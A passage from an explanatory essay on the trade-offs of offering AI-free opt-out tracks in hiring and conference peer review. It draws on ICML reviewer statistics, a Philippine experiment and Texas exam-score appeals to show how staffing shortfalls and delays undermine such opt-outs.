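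The employer could wait until the recruiter has finished before making any offers. That treats the tracks equally, but everyone waits six more days and some of the best applicants may take other jobs. It could hire a second recruiter, but that costs money and the new recruiter may mark differently. Or it could make the opt-out hard to find so that fewer people use it, which is the cheapest option for the employer but the worst one for Dana.

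The AI track isn't always faster, as the slow reviews in the Philippine experiment showed. Even if an AI can interview everyone in a day, interviewees still have to wait when a person must approve every result.

Staffing was a problem at ICML too. Authors required AI-free review for 29 percent of papers, but only 16 percent of reviewers preferred to work that way. From the start, the conference required authors who asked for AI-free review to be willing to review without AI themselves. It also assigned the AI-free policy to many reviewers who had no preference, and 63 percent of reviewers ended up working under it. The requirement for authors shifts some of the extra work of an opt-out to the people who request it. This works where authors also review, but job applicants can't take on recruiters' work in the same way.

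Overwork can also turn a human track back into an AI one, because overloaded reviewers may use AI themselves. Among the ICML reviewers who used language models, 76 percent said the models saved them time, and many of those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use blamed their workload. A company that gives two recruiters a thousand opt-out applications should expect some of the reviewing to be done with AI.

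Delay can also make a correct decision useless. In Texas, new exam scores arrive weeks after the school year ends. Some students spend those weeks believing that they have failed and may have to take a remedial class or give up sport. The Austin Chronicle reported that the Arlington schools that won higher scores got them only in December 2025, after the state had published the ratings that depend on them. Similarly, winning an appeal doesn't help a job applicant if the employer has already filled its last job. For the appeal to matter, the employer has to hold a job open or give priority for the next one to applicants who win their appeals.
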